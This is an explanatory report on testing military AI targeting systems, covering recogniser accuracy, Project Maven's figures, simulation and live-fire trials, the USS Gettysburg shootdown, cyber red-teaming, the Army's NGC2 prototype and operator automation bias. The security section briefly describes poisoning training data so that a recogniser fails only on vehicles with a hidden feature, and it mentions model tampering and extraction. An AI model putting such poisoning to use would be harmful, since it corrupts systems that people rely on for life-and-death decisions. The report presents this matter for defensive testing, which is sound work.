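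A recogniser will usually give the same answer if testers show it the same image twice, so they learn more by shifting the image slightly or filming the vehicle on another pass. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that training a model involves random starting values and a random order of examples, which makes results hard to reproduce. Two models trained on identical data may miss different launchers, so test results apply only to the trained version tested.

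An algorithm can also score well for the wrong reason. If every launcher in the training and test images stands on a concrete pad, the algorithm may have learned to recognise concrete. Testers can check for this by using methods that show which parts of an image most affect the output, or by photographing a bus on a concrete pad and seeing whether the algorithm labels it a launcher.

As one safeguard for conditions that no test covered, the guidebook describes a monitor that checks whether each input resembles the conditions the model was trained on. If it does not, the system switches to a more dependable alternative, which for the launcher might mean sending the image to an analyst without a label. The monitor also needs testing, because it could pass unfamiliar images as familiar or send analysts more images than they can review.

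### Camouflage and decoys

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He thought it better suited to large offensives where targets are in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, but it shows that recall measured on uncovered vehicles may be a poor guide to performance after a few months of war.

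Camouflage mainly lowers recall, while decoys lower precision. C4ISRNET reports that in a US exercise in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open in satellite imagery, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The inflatable was the intended target, so the exercise counted as a success. Against an enemy who used inflatables as decoys, the same detection would be a false alarm. Testers have to decide whether an inflatable counts as a target before they score the images, and a fair test of a tank recogniser should include both real tanks and good imitations.

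Manual 5000.101 requires realistic survivability and lethality testing to include evasion (deliberate attempts to deceive the model) and attacks that corrupt its data. A team playing the enemy could repaint vehicles, put up netting, park lorries in the formation of a missile battery and watch what the algorithm marks as targets. The team should be free to change its methods during the trial, because a high score against netting the model was trained on doesn't show how it would handle another type.

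### What formal methods can prove

Testing covers only the images tried, whereas formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within stated limits. For example, engineers might prove that changing the brightness of a particular launcher image by up to 5% will never alter the label the algorithm gives it. An ordinary test would have to sample from a vast number of possible changes and might miss one that alters the label.

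Such a proof covers only that image and that kind of change, and it does not show that the label was right. An algorithm that calls a fuel tanker a launcher at every level of brightness would satisfy the same property. Engineers cannot easily state the broader requirement, that the algorithm should mark all launchers and nothing else, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like in a radar image.

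Network size is another limit. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, whereas computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that connect the neurons. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can accumulate. Formal methods are easier to apply to the conventional software around the model. For example, engineers could prove that the program converting image positions into map coordinates never swaps latitude and longitude, which would prevent one error that could send a missile to the wrong place.

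### Maven against human analysts

The most widely cited accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations at the 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to Military Times, Maven's rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) includes the article's opening. Manson told Tech Policy Press that she had visited the corps in about 2023 for an unclassified demonstration.

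These figures describe Maven's recognition algorithms at that time. CSIS distinguishes these algorithms from the Maven Smart System, which displays their detections. The percentage of objects identified correctly leaves out much of the confusion matrix. If 60% was the recall, Maven missed four objects in ten, and the number of false alarms is unknown. If 60% was the share of detected objects that Maven labelled correctly, the number of missed objects is unknown.

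The overall score also depends on the weather in the test images. An algorithm that scores 70% in good weather and 30% in bad weather will score 60% overall if a quarter of the images show bad weather, and 40% if three-quarters do. A commander who expects to fight in winter should ask for the two scores separately.

Newer public figures are hard to find. In 2026, War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, still gave the 2024 numbers as the most recent and reported that the Pentagon had no independent way to measure whether the gap had narrowed. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically by all accounts, but gives no new recognition rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2022, refers in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* to improving its models "to meet or exceed" human performance, which leaves open whether they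 have reached that level. The military probably has better numbers than it publishes, since AFCEA, a defence technology association, reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne tested and adjusted its algorithms every 90 days.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) investigated the results of strikes and found no evidence that introducing Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This challenges claims that the system has already made strikes safer. Strike results can't replace a recognition test, though, because civilian deaths also depend on where a force fights, which targets it chooses and how much risk its commanders accept.

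The human score also needs some caution. Seif and colleagues note that people usually create the ground truth for image tests by marking objects by hand. If the people who labelled the images were right only 84% of the time, a perfect algorithm would score 84% against their labels. Testers can avoid this problem by parking vehicles themselves and recording the positions.

Even if the comparison was fair, an algorithm that does worse than an analyst on the same images may still find more launchers, because it can search far more of them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Suppose 100 launchers are spread evenly over a large set of images, and the analysts have time to review only a tenth of the set. With a recall of 84% they will find about eight launchers.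 An algorithm with a recall of 60% will find 60 in the full set, though somebody must then deal with its false alarms.

The two percentages also don't determine how well an analyst and Maven perform together. The ranges below assume that both percentages are recall on the same launchers and, for now, that the analyst and Maven don't influence each other. If a launcher counts as found when either one spots it, together they will find between 84% and 100%, depending on how many launchers both miss. If the analyst checks only the vehicles Maven has marked, they will find between 44% and 60%.

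In practice, the algorithm's marks may influence the analyst. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. An analyst who accepts every mark and looks at nothing else will find only the 60% of the launchers that the algorithm marked, and will approve all the false alarms.

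## Testing the connected chain in simulation, exercises and live fire

A strike can fail even when an algorithm marks the right truck, because the next system may misread the message or receive it too late. Different companies usually build the satellite, the fusion software, the command system and the missile, sometimes decades apart. Testers therefore join them in stages, starting with cheap tests that they can repeat thousands of times and finishing with a handful of live shots.

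### From interface tests to live fire

An interface test checks whether one system correctly reads what another sends. Engineers might send a launcher's coordinates from the fusion software to the command system and compare the values at both ends. They might also send messages that are late, damaged or repeated. These tests catch mismatched units, map references and clocks, and engineers can rerun them after every software update. They don't check whether the target was identified correctly, so the coordinates of a fuel tanker mistaken for a launcher would still pass.

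Testers can also replay recorded sensor data through several connected systems. They can score the result if they logged the true position of every vehicle during the recording, and they can compare two versions of the software on identical input. But the recorded data can't change in response to what the software does. If the software asks a drone to circle round and film the other side of a truck, testers have no such footage to replay.

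Mixed trials, which testers call live, virtual and constructive, combine real people using real equipment, real people in simulators, and simulated people using simulated equipment. For example, a real drone could film a real truck on a range while a fighter crew sits in a simulator a thousand miles away and a computer simulates the missile and 200 other vehicles. In March 2025 the US Missile Defense Agency and the Navy tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target and fired a simulated interceptor at it, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the operational test office. This could show that the Navy ship was able to detect and follow the target, but not that a real interceptor would have hit it.

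The Pentagon links its ranges and laboratories for such trials through the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, a permanent network described in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014). The operational test office, DOT&E, supports expanding it. DOT&E writes in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, that testers of long-range chains need realistic command networks that can join sensors to weapons across the services and across classification levels, in any mix of live, recorded and simulated parts.

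A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object, updated as new data arrive. A general simulation might represent a typical drone, while a twin would represent one particular drone, with its worn camera and current software. Testers could fly the twin through a thousand different weather conditions in an afternoon. The results will mislead them if the twin no longer matches the drone, for instance because nobody recorded a repair.

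Live firing tests a real missile against a real target in real weather, so it can expose effects that nobody thought to model. It also produces very little data. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a new American anti-radar missile, succeeded in fiscal 2025. From three shots alone, the missile's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 91%. The two failures still gave engineers specific problems to investigate.

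### How testers check a simulation

Testers validate a simulation by using it to predict the result of a live trial, then running the trial to check the prediction. They can't use live data that engineers used to adjust the simulation, just as developers can't test a recogniser on its training images. An official then accredits the simulation, which means accepting it for a stated purpose.

Counting hits is a weak way to compare a simulation with live fire. Suppose a simulation predicts that 90% of missiles will hit, and seven out of ten live missiles do. If the prediction were right, seven or fewer hits would still happen about 7% of the time, so the testers can't be sure that the simulation is wrong. They learn more by comparing the missile's path, the delay at each handover and the location error, because a single shot gives them hundreds of measurements. Even close agreement supports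 the simulation only under conditions like those of the trial.

Simulation can test weapons in conditions that no range could stage. The operational test office says the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility for simulated air combat, made it possible to test the F-35 adequately because it could present dense enemy defences. The office also wants the facility to cover more aircraft, weapons and cyberattacks.

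DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two such models for operational testing. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans. It rejected one test plan and another programme's master plan for testing because neither programme had the resources to validate its simulations.

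Missile defence has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Missile Defense Agency was developing a simulation of its whole system, from sensors to interceptors, but removed the funding in fiscal 2024. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. The agency would also need realistic flight tests to validate the simulation, but DOT&E reports that it often designs flights to demonstrate one new capability. Flight tests are therefore likely to provide the least support for simulations of complicated attacks, which are the ones the agency most needs.

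### What to measure from end to end

The product formula for the chain's success needs results from connected steps, and a single pass or fail would not tell engineers which connection to repair. Testers can use five measures:

- **Time from detection to effect** runs from the moment the sensor captures the target to the moment the weapon hits. A clock that starts when an alert appears on a screen leaves out the time the data spent waiting. Testers should report the slowest cases as well as the average, since those are the ones in which the launcher gets away.
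- **Location error** is the distance between the position one system passes to the next and the target's true position at that moment. Measuring it at every handover shows where it grows.
- **Duplicate and lost tracks** are cases in which one truck appears as two, or disappears from the display while it is still there. A duplicate could lead a commander to send a second missile to an empty road.
- **Correct engagements** need two figures: the share of real targets that the force hit, and the share of its attacks that were on real targets. The trial must include vehicles that the crew ought to leave alone.
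- **Behaviour when a link fails** covers how soon operators learn of the failure, whether the display marks old positions as old, what a weapon already in flight does, and whether duplicates appear once the link returns.

All five depend on ground truth, so every vehicle in the trial needs a position logger, and the loggers' clocks need to be synchronized. DOT&E asks for better tools to collect such data consistently across different ranges and weapons.

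### A launcher on the move

Suppose the launcher is driving at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour. The drone's report takes 20 seconds to become a fused track, staff take 90 seconds to approve the strike, the order takes 10 seconds to reach the fighter, and the missile flies for 60 seconds. In those three minutes, the launcher travels 1.8 kilometres, so the drone must keep sending new positions while the missile is in the air.

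Say the last position the missile receives will be 12 seconds old at impact. The missile assumes that the truck has kept its speed and direction. If its estimate of the speed is typically wrong by 1 metre per second, that adds 12 metres of error along the road. The drone's own measurement adds a typical error of 10 metres, and a conversion between map systems adds another 8. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, with the typical error as its standard deviation, the combined error is

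√(10² + 8² + 12²) ≈ 17.5 metres

A seeker that can search 50 metres in either direction along the road will have the truck in view more than 99% of the time.

If the link fails 30 seconds earlier, the last position is 42 seconds old at impact. The combined error rises to about 44 metres, and the truck is out of view in roughly a quarter of attempts, even if it never brakes or turns.

A clock fault can be worse. If the drone's clock is five seconds fast, the missile will treat every position as five seconds newer than it is and aim 50 metres behind the truck. With the link working, the missile would lose about half its targets. The drone and the missile could pass their separate tests, because neither test compares their clocks. A joint trial would show that the error always lies behind the truck and doubles when the truck drives twice as fast.

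Engineers could widen the seeker's search to recover some of the misses, but it would then see more fuel tankers too.

### Test practice in 2025

Testers often can't get the models they need to join a chain together. *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined eight weapons programmes, including the F-35 and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. None of the plans it reviewed considered using digital twins to test in repeated cycles during development. Air Force testers said that getting a contractor's data and models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Officials from nearly half the programmes had not consulted testers when drawing up the acquisition strategy, which is when the Pentagon could most easily have written access to the models into the contract.

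The eight programmes were not a representative sample, and GAO was mainly interested in getting weapons to troops faster. But the lack of access also matters for accuracy. Without a working model of the missile, testers have nothing to connect to a simulated drone, and they have to wait for the real missile to find out whether the missile and drone keep the same time.

The Army's test command has run an event with live and virtual equipment at sites across the country, and it uses digital models of its vehicle ranges to simulate weather that the real ranges don't have that day. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and using digital twins more widely. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

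The Defense Science Board (2024) put joint mission threads first among its findings and recommendations on testing. Practice lags behind. US Cyber Command's main collection of connected systems had no operational test as a whole in fiscal 2025, although its components kept changing on separate schedules. DOT&E judged the testing in 26 evaluations that year and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that the system tested did not represent the one troops received.

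### Scarlet Dragon and Project Convergence

Most military exercises with connected AI systems are demonstrations, although press releases tend to call them tests. A demonstration shows that something can work at least once, while a test has pass criteria written beforehand and a scorer who doesn't benefit from a pass.

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercise series, which began in 2020 as a table-top exercise at corps headquarters and now takes place three times a year. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes the December 2025 exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The 18th Field Artillery Brigade practised loading a HIMARS rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft, driving it off and quickly carrying out a fire mission with target data from Maven. In another part,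 Sentinel radars from the 82nd Airborne Division and air defence vehicles from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade tracked Apache helicopters and drones, and sent the data to corps headquarters.

The exercise used real units and equipment, and connected systems that the Army often tests separately. St Clair, an Army major, reports that it "validated" some of the tracking, but gives no times, location errors, lost tracks or hit rates. An imagery warrant officer who took part said he liked it because it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That is a sensible way to look for new ideas, because soldiers will try more things and admit to more failures when nobody is grading them, but it can't give a commander a failure rate.

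The Army could turn the rocket launcher's part of the exercise into a test fairly cheaply. Beforehand, it would write down that the launcher must receive the right target's coordinates within, say, five minutes, accurate to 20 metres, in at least 18 of 20 missions. An outside team would place the targets, add a few decoys, cut the data link without warning during some missions, and score the results.

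Project Convergence is the Army's larger series of experiments. In the first, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2020, the Army passed target data from satellites and drones to artillery, and Army leaders said that the time from detecting a target to firing on it had fallen from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That figure is hard to use as evidence for the chain without knowing which events marked the start and end of the measurement, how many attempts it covers and how many of them had the wrong coordinates. Even if the network did save that much time, it would not correct a clock that runs five seconds fast, as in the launcher example.

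### The USS Gettysburg

The cruiser that shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024 was responsible for coordinating air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. The Navy's redacted investigation, published a year later, describes failures in several connections between the ship and the aircraft it was protecting.

One fault was between IFF and the ship's shared air picture. The investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, lists stale IFF displays and IFF replies that did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. With a fault like that, a jet can answer the IFF query correctly and still not appear as friendly, because the software hasn't attached the reply to the right track.

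The second was Link 16, which normally carries messages in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity. The investigators listed a problem with these messages among the ship's deficiencies. The link had also failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times, but it came back more than two hours before the ship fired. After that, a test that checked only whether the link was up would have shown a pass.

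Communication between people had also broken down. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. Commanders then switched some of the strike jets to defending the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the ship came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed. When two more jets approached, the crew had them tagged as "unknown". An early-warning aircraft overhead might have corrected the mistake, but its radar was having problems too.

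The connection for stopping an attack was the last to fail. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second jet. A quick order would have mattered more if the ship had also fired at a third jet it had targeted.

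A test before deployment could probably have exposed the IFF fault. Other ships in the fleet had it too, so it did not depend on that night's conditions. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, affecting identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. After that, the main failure was that the strike group left the known IFF problems largely unaddressed and did not inform the watch.

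Liberty Nation's opinion article *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes a statement that the Gettysburg had intercepted a target with its updated combat software earlier in 2024. If so, the ship had apparently passed a live-fire trial, which showed that it could hit what it aimed at. Testing whether it could identify friendly aircraft would have required flying friendly jets back through the same airspace as the targets and counting how many the ship marked as unknown.

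A test would also have needed many aircraft, because the IFF faults were intermittent. If a fault affected one returning aircraft in 50, a trial with 20 aircraft would have had only a one-in-three chance of revealing it. Testers would have needed 149 aircraft for a 95% chance. The group had trained together at sea for only two days, and one official complained that "we never got the chance to say 'that does not work'" and try something else.

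Finding the software fault might not have prevented the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the type of combat system the cruiser uses and started 15 training initiatives.

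A trial before departure would also have revealed little about the state of the equipment three months later. The strike group could have repeated a small part of the trial every day at sea by having one jet fly a known route past the cruiser and telling each new watch whether the jet had appeared as a friend.

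## Securing the data, networks and software against attack

The faults aboard the Gettysburg were accidental, but an enemy can cause similar faults on purpose and choose when they happen. A chain that completes 299 trials without a failure may still have a flaw that an attacker can trigger. Security testers therefore try to make the chain fail, then measure how each failure affects the mission.

### What security has to establish

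A commander needs evidence that the data are authentic and unaltered, that only authorised people and programs can act, that the software is the approved version, and that the force can carry on after an attacker gets in.

When a drone reports a launcher's coordinates, it can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiving system repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, so an attacker without the key can't alter the coordinates undetected. The code confirms that the message came from the drone, but not that the coordinates are right. If false satellite-navigation signals have shifted the drone's estimate of its own position by 300 metres, the drone may send a valid code with launcher coordinates that are also 300 metres off. Jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise, is usually easier to notice than false signals because the data stop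 arriving.

Corrupted training data can be hard to detect. An attacker who altered some of the images or labels might make a recogniser fail only on vehicles with a particular feature. If none of the test images showed that feature, the altered model could score as well as a clean one. Developers therefore need records of where each batch of training data came from and who has changed it since, and testers should get their own images from a different source.

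Limits on access should apply to programs as well as people. A program that forecasts fuel use should not be able to change target coordinates, and a weather officer should not be able to approve a strike. The system also needs to record which person or program took each action. Otherwise, investigators of a strike on the wrong target might never learn whether an analyst, a program or an intruder had changed the coordinates.

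Engineers confirm that software is the approved version by calculating a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the version tested. This check misses tampering by an attacker who compromised a supplier before the tests, because the testers would have approved the altered version. To protect the supply chain, testers also need to trace components back to their makers. They ask for a bill of materials, which lists a product's parts and the outside code in it, and examine the computers and tools the contractor uses to write the software.

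### Assessing the risk to the mission

Two Pentagon manuals set out how to test systems against these attacks. Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), comes from the operational test office and covers physical attack, jamming and radiation as well as cyberattack. Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February and covers cyber testing during a system's development and again whenever the system changes. Both start with a mission-based risk assessment, because no programme can test every component against every attack.

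For the launcher, a working group would start with the mission of hitting the truck within the forty minutes it spends outside the tunnel. The group would then break the mission into functions and mark those the mission depends on. These would include supplying the fused position, without which the strike would stop, but not keeping the archive of last month's reports.

The group then lists everything an attacker might reach, including data links, maintenance laptops, cloud servers, suppliers and staff. Intelligence officers describe what likely enemies can do, what opportunities they have and what they want. The group also collects records of known flaws, earlier test results and the incident response plan.

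Manual 5000.103 requires a wargame in which people playing the attacker work with cyber defenders, operators and design engineers. The group works out how an attacker could get from an entry point to a critical function. For example, if someone proposes altering the launcher's position inside the software that converts map coordinates, an engineer can say whether any later system would check the result, and an operator can say whether anyone would notice a 300-metre shift on a busy screen.

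The group finishes with a ranked list of attack scenarios, each with recommended fixes and tests. The ranking may differ from the severity scores in public databases of software flaws. A critical flaw on a server that only stores old reports could rank below a moderate flaw in the map software.

The ranking still depends on judgement, because nobody has a failure rate for an attack that an enemy hasn't tried, and the players in a wargame may not think of every path. Manual 5000.103 therefore says the assessment should inform later testing without limiting it. Manual 5000.99 requires the group to update the assessment at each acquisition decision and throughout the system's service, and to check its conclusions against test data.

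### Cooperative tests and the adversarial assessment

In a cooperative test, the testers work openly with the people who built and run the system. They can read the design documents, scan the code for known flaws and try to get past the security features, while an engineer explains what they are seeing. They try to find as many weaknesses as possible while these are still cheap to fix. The engineers then make repairs, and the testers repeat the attacks and check that the repairs haven't created new weaknesses.

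Manual 5000.103 forbids test teams to leave out a component or change the test plan because they know the component will fail. Without this rule, a programme manager could drop the weakest radio from the test and report a clean result for everything else. Running the test is also the only way to learn how much damage a known flaw does. The manual suggests searching the system for intrusions beforehand, since a compromised system makes a poor baseline.

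An adversarial assessment comes closer to wartime conditions. A red team, specialists who imitate an enemy's methods, attacks the system while an ordinary unit uses it for its mission and the unit's own defenders try to stop the attack. The National Security Agency must certify the red team if the test takes place on the Pentagon's networks. Manual 5000.99 calls for attacks from three starting positions, where they apply: no access, remote access only, and both remote and physical access. The last two show how much harm someone could do after stealing a password or bribing a technician, even if the outer defences are good.

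Developmental testers also use adversarial methods, but they agree on them with the developers to make the most of short test periods. Their work doesn't replace the operational test, because defenders who know when and how an attack will come will probably spot it sooner than they would in a war.

The red team logs each action and its time, and the testers compare this log with what the defenders noticed. They count missed attacks and false alarms, and time the recovery. Suppose the red team alters the launcher's track ten minutes after the truck leaves the tunnel. The defenders notice 15 minutes later and need another 20 minutes to restore the correct data. By then, 45 minutes after the truck left the tunnel, the launcher is back underground. Both manuals call for recovery to be judged against the mission, so this recovery would be too slow, though it might be acceptable for an office network.

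When an attack is too costly or impractical to carry out in a test, the testers may use a "white card", which simulates the event by telling the participants that, for example, a server has failed. This shows how the crew respond, but gives no evidence that an enemy could have brought down the server. Manual 5000.99 therefore requires reports to list every white card and its effect on the results.

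A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. The team may have had two weeks, whereas a hostile intelligence service may have two years and a source inside a supplier. Testers should also combine attacks, since a force might cope with jamming or a false track but not with both. The 2026 manual calls for assessing what happens when several weaknesses are exploited at once, and for testing with poor and interrupted communications.

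The manuals cover AI only briefly, each in a short table entry telling testers to consider corrupted training data and altered analytics. The 2026 manual also lists tampering with the model's parameters and attempts to extract a copy of the model, which an enemy could study for weaknesses. The entries give no method or pass mark, so two teams could follow them and test very different things.

### Permission to run on a military network

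A system normally needs an authority to operate before it goes into service on a military network. This is a decision by a designated official, called the authorising official, to accept the remaining security risk. More limited permissions exist for testing a system or connecting it to a network, and tests on a closed range need none of these permissions.

Getting full authority can take 12 to 18 months. The programme first classifies the system by the harm a breach could cause. It then selects security controls, often several hundred, ranging from password rules to the handling of backups. Engineers implement and document each control, and an assessor checks them. The programme writes a plan for fixing whatever failed, and the official reads the file and decides. Paperwork and waiting for assessors take up much of the time, and a significant change to the system can reopen the review. A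 company that updates its software every two weeks would produce 26 to 39 newer versions during that time.

Continuous authorisation is meant to solve this. The official approves the way an organisation builds, checks and monitors its software, and the organisation can then release updates without a separate decision on each. In 2022 the Pentagon set three conditions: continuous monitoring of the security controls, the ability to respond to attacks in real time, and an approved process for secure development. Automated tools scan each update and can block one that fails. The official monitors the results and can withdraw the authorisation.

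This gets security fixes to troops faster, which improves safety. It also makes the development process a possible source of common-cause failure, because an attacker who controlled it could put the same malicious code into every update. Scanners are good at finding known flaws, but they usually won't detect that a programmer has swapped two map references.

Neither kind of authorisation provides much evidence of a model's accuracy. The assessor checks who can log in, whether the system records their actions and whether the software has known weaknesses, but nobody has to compare the model's output with ground truth. A recogniser that marked every bus as a launcher could pass all these checks if it ran on a well-defended server. Manual 5000.103 requires programmes to give the authorising official all current cyber test results before each decision, but those results mainly concern resistance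 to attack.

Weak security can undermine the evidence of a model's accuracy. If an intruder can replace the tested model, or if nobody can tell which version is running, the commander can no longer rely much on the recall score from testing. An assurance case therefore needs claims about both security and accuracy.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control memo

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's planned replacement for much of its battlefield network. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: the applications that soldiers use, a shared store of data, the computers and cloud services underneath, and the radios and satellite links that carry the information. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype in summer 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners.

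On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), a Reuters story, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The system also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws still awaiting assessment.

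*Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau) quotes Chiulli's assessment of the prototype: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Chiulli added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure, and that an enemy was likely to gain lasting access undetected. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

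The flaw counts are the least informative part of the memo. Scanners raise false alarms, and attackers can't reach many of the real flaws, so 200 unassessed flaws might include two dangerous ones or fifty. The missing access limits and logs were more serious because they affected the whole platform. One stolen account could have exposed everything, and the Army would have had little chance of reconstructing what the thief did.

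Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true but doesn't answer the criticism of how the combined system controlled access and hosted other companies' software. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. He expected the Army to soon grant continuous authorisation to the Palantir cloud service the prototype relied on.

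Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) also reports the view that officials should have raised the memo's concerns in a discussion instead of writing them down. A written list lets testers check each repair later and lets people outside the programme see what the problems were, though a conversation might well have been quicker.

Anduril's defence that this was an early prototype is reasonable, since developmental testing is meant to find such faults. But soldiers were already using the prototype in live-fire exercises. In an article published on 30 September, Anduril said that soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, had fired 26 howitzer missions with its software running alongside older equipment, and that the new system let them fire "in seconds". Those missions are evidence of speed, but they don't show whether an intruder could have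 changed the coordinates.

By the summer of 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials say that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside the tests, and the Army has turned away vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. These steps address the unassessed software. The article gives less detail on the access limits and logs, although it describes "layered security controls" behind a new login. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and that difficulty could easily have led them to share accounts or stay logged in.

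During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of a breach. Quarantining an application could stop an attack from spreading, but a false alarm would take a healthy application away from troops who might need it. If the tools wrongly flagged each application once every thousand hours, a headquarters running 40 applications round the clock would lose about one a day. Testers need to measure the false-alarm rate and the share of real intrusions that the tools catch, and see whether crews can finish a fire mission without a quarantined application. Some soldiers at the 2026 exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup, mainly because they were still learning to use their tablets.

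Most of the public evidence for the fixes comes from the officials responsible for them. The Army's test command reported good progress after an exercise in January and February 2026, but according to GAO, the command put off reviewing the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats until future events. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army made its first major award beyond the prototype in June, choosing Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the shared data layer. The Army has asked for about $4 billion for the system in fiscal 2027 and tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

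## Testing commanders and operators together with the system

An intruder who shifts a launcher's coordinates by 300 metres will fail if an analyst notices that the new position is in a lake. But accurate software and a competent analyst can together produce wrong strikes if the analyst has stopped checking the software's output. To find out how often either happens, testers have to test the person and the software together.

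Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations to strike, and a share q of them are right. Operators approve a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

wrong strikes approved = 1,000 × (1 − q) × b

right targets rejected = 1,000 × q × (1 − a)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 strike recommendations, of which 90% are correct. If the operators approve 95% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, they reject 45 real targets and approve 20 wrong strikes. Now suppose the developers raise the system's accuracy to 95%. The operators see fewer mistakes, check less carefully and approve 60% of the wrong recommendations. They now approve 30 wrong strikes, although the software is better. The upgrade reduces wrong strikes only if the operators approve less than 40% of the wrong recommendations, and a test of the software alone can't measure that rate.

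This is a realistic worry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Calibrated reliance

Operators' reliance on a system is calibrated when it matches the level justified by the system's accuracy in the current conditions. For example, an analyst might accept most of a recogniser's marks on a clear day but check every mark against the original image on a hazy one.

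Over-reliance means depending on the system more than its performance justifies, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software gave no alert. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because a launcher that nobody noticed doesn't appear in any report. Under-reliance means depending on the system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good automated advice.

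People can also misread a system that is working correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code. The captain fired, believing it was an Iranian fighter.

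Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected a correct identification. At least part of it seems to have been misreading, since someone has to work out from a series of altitude figures whether an aircraft is climbing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and believed a wrong classification. An order to trust the computer more would therefore not have prevented that shootdown, though it might have saved the airliner.

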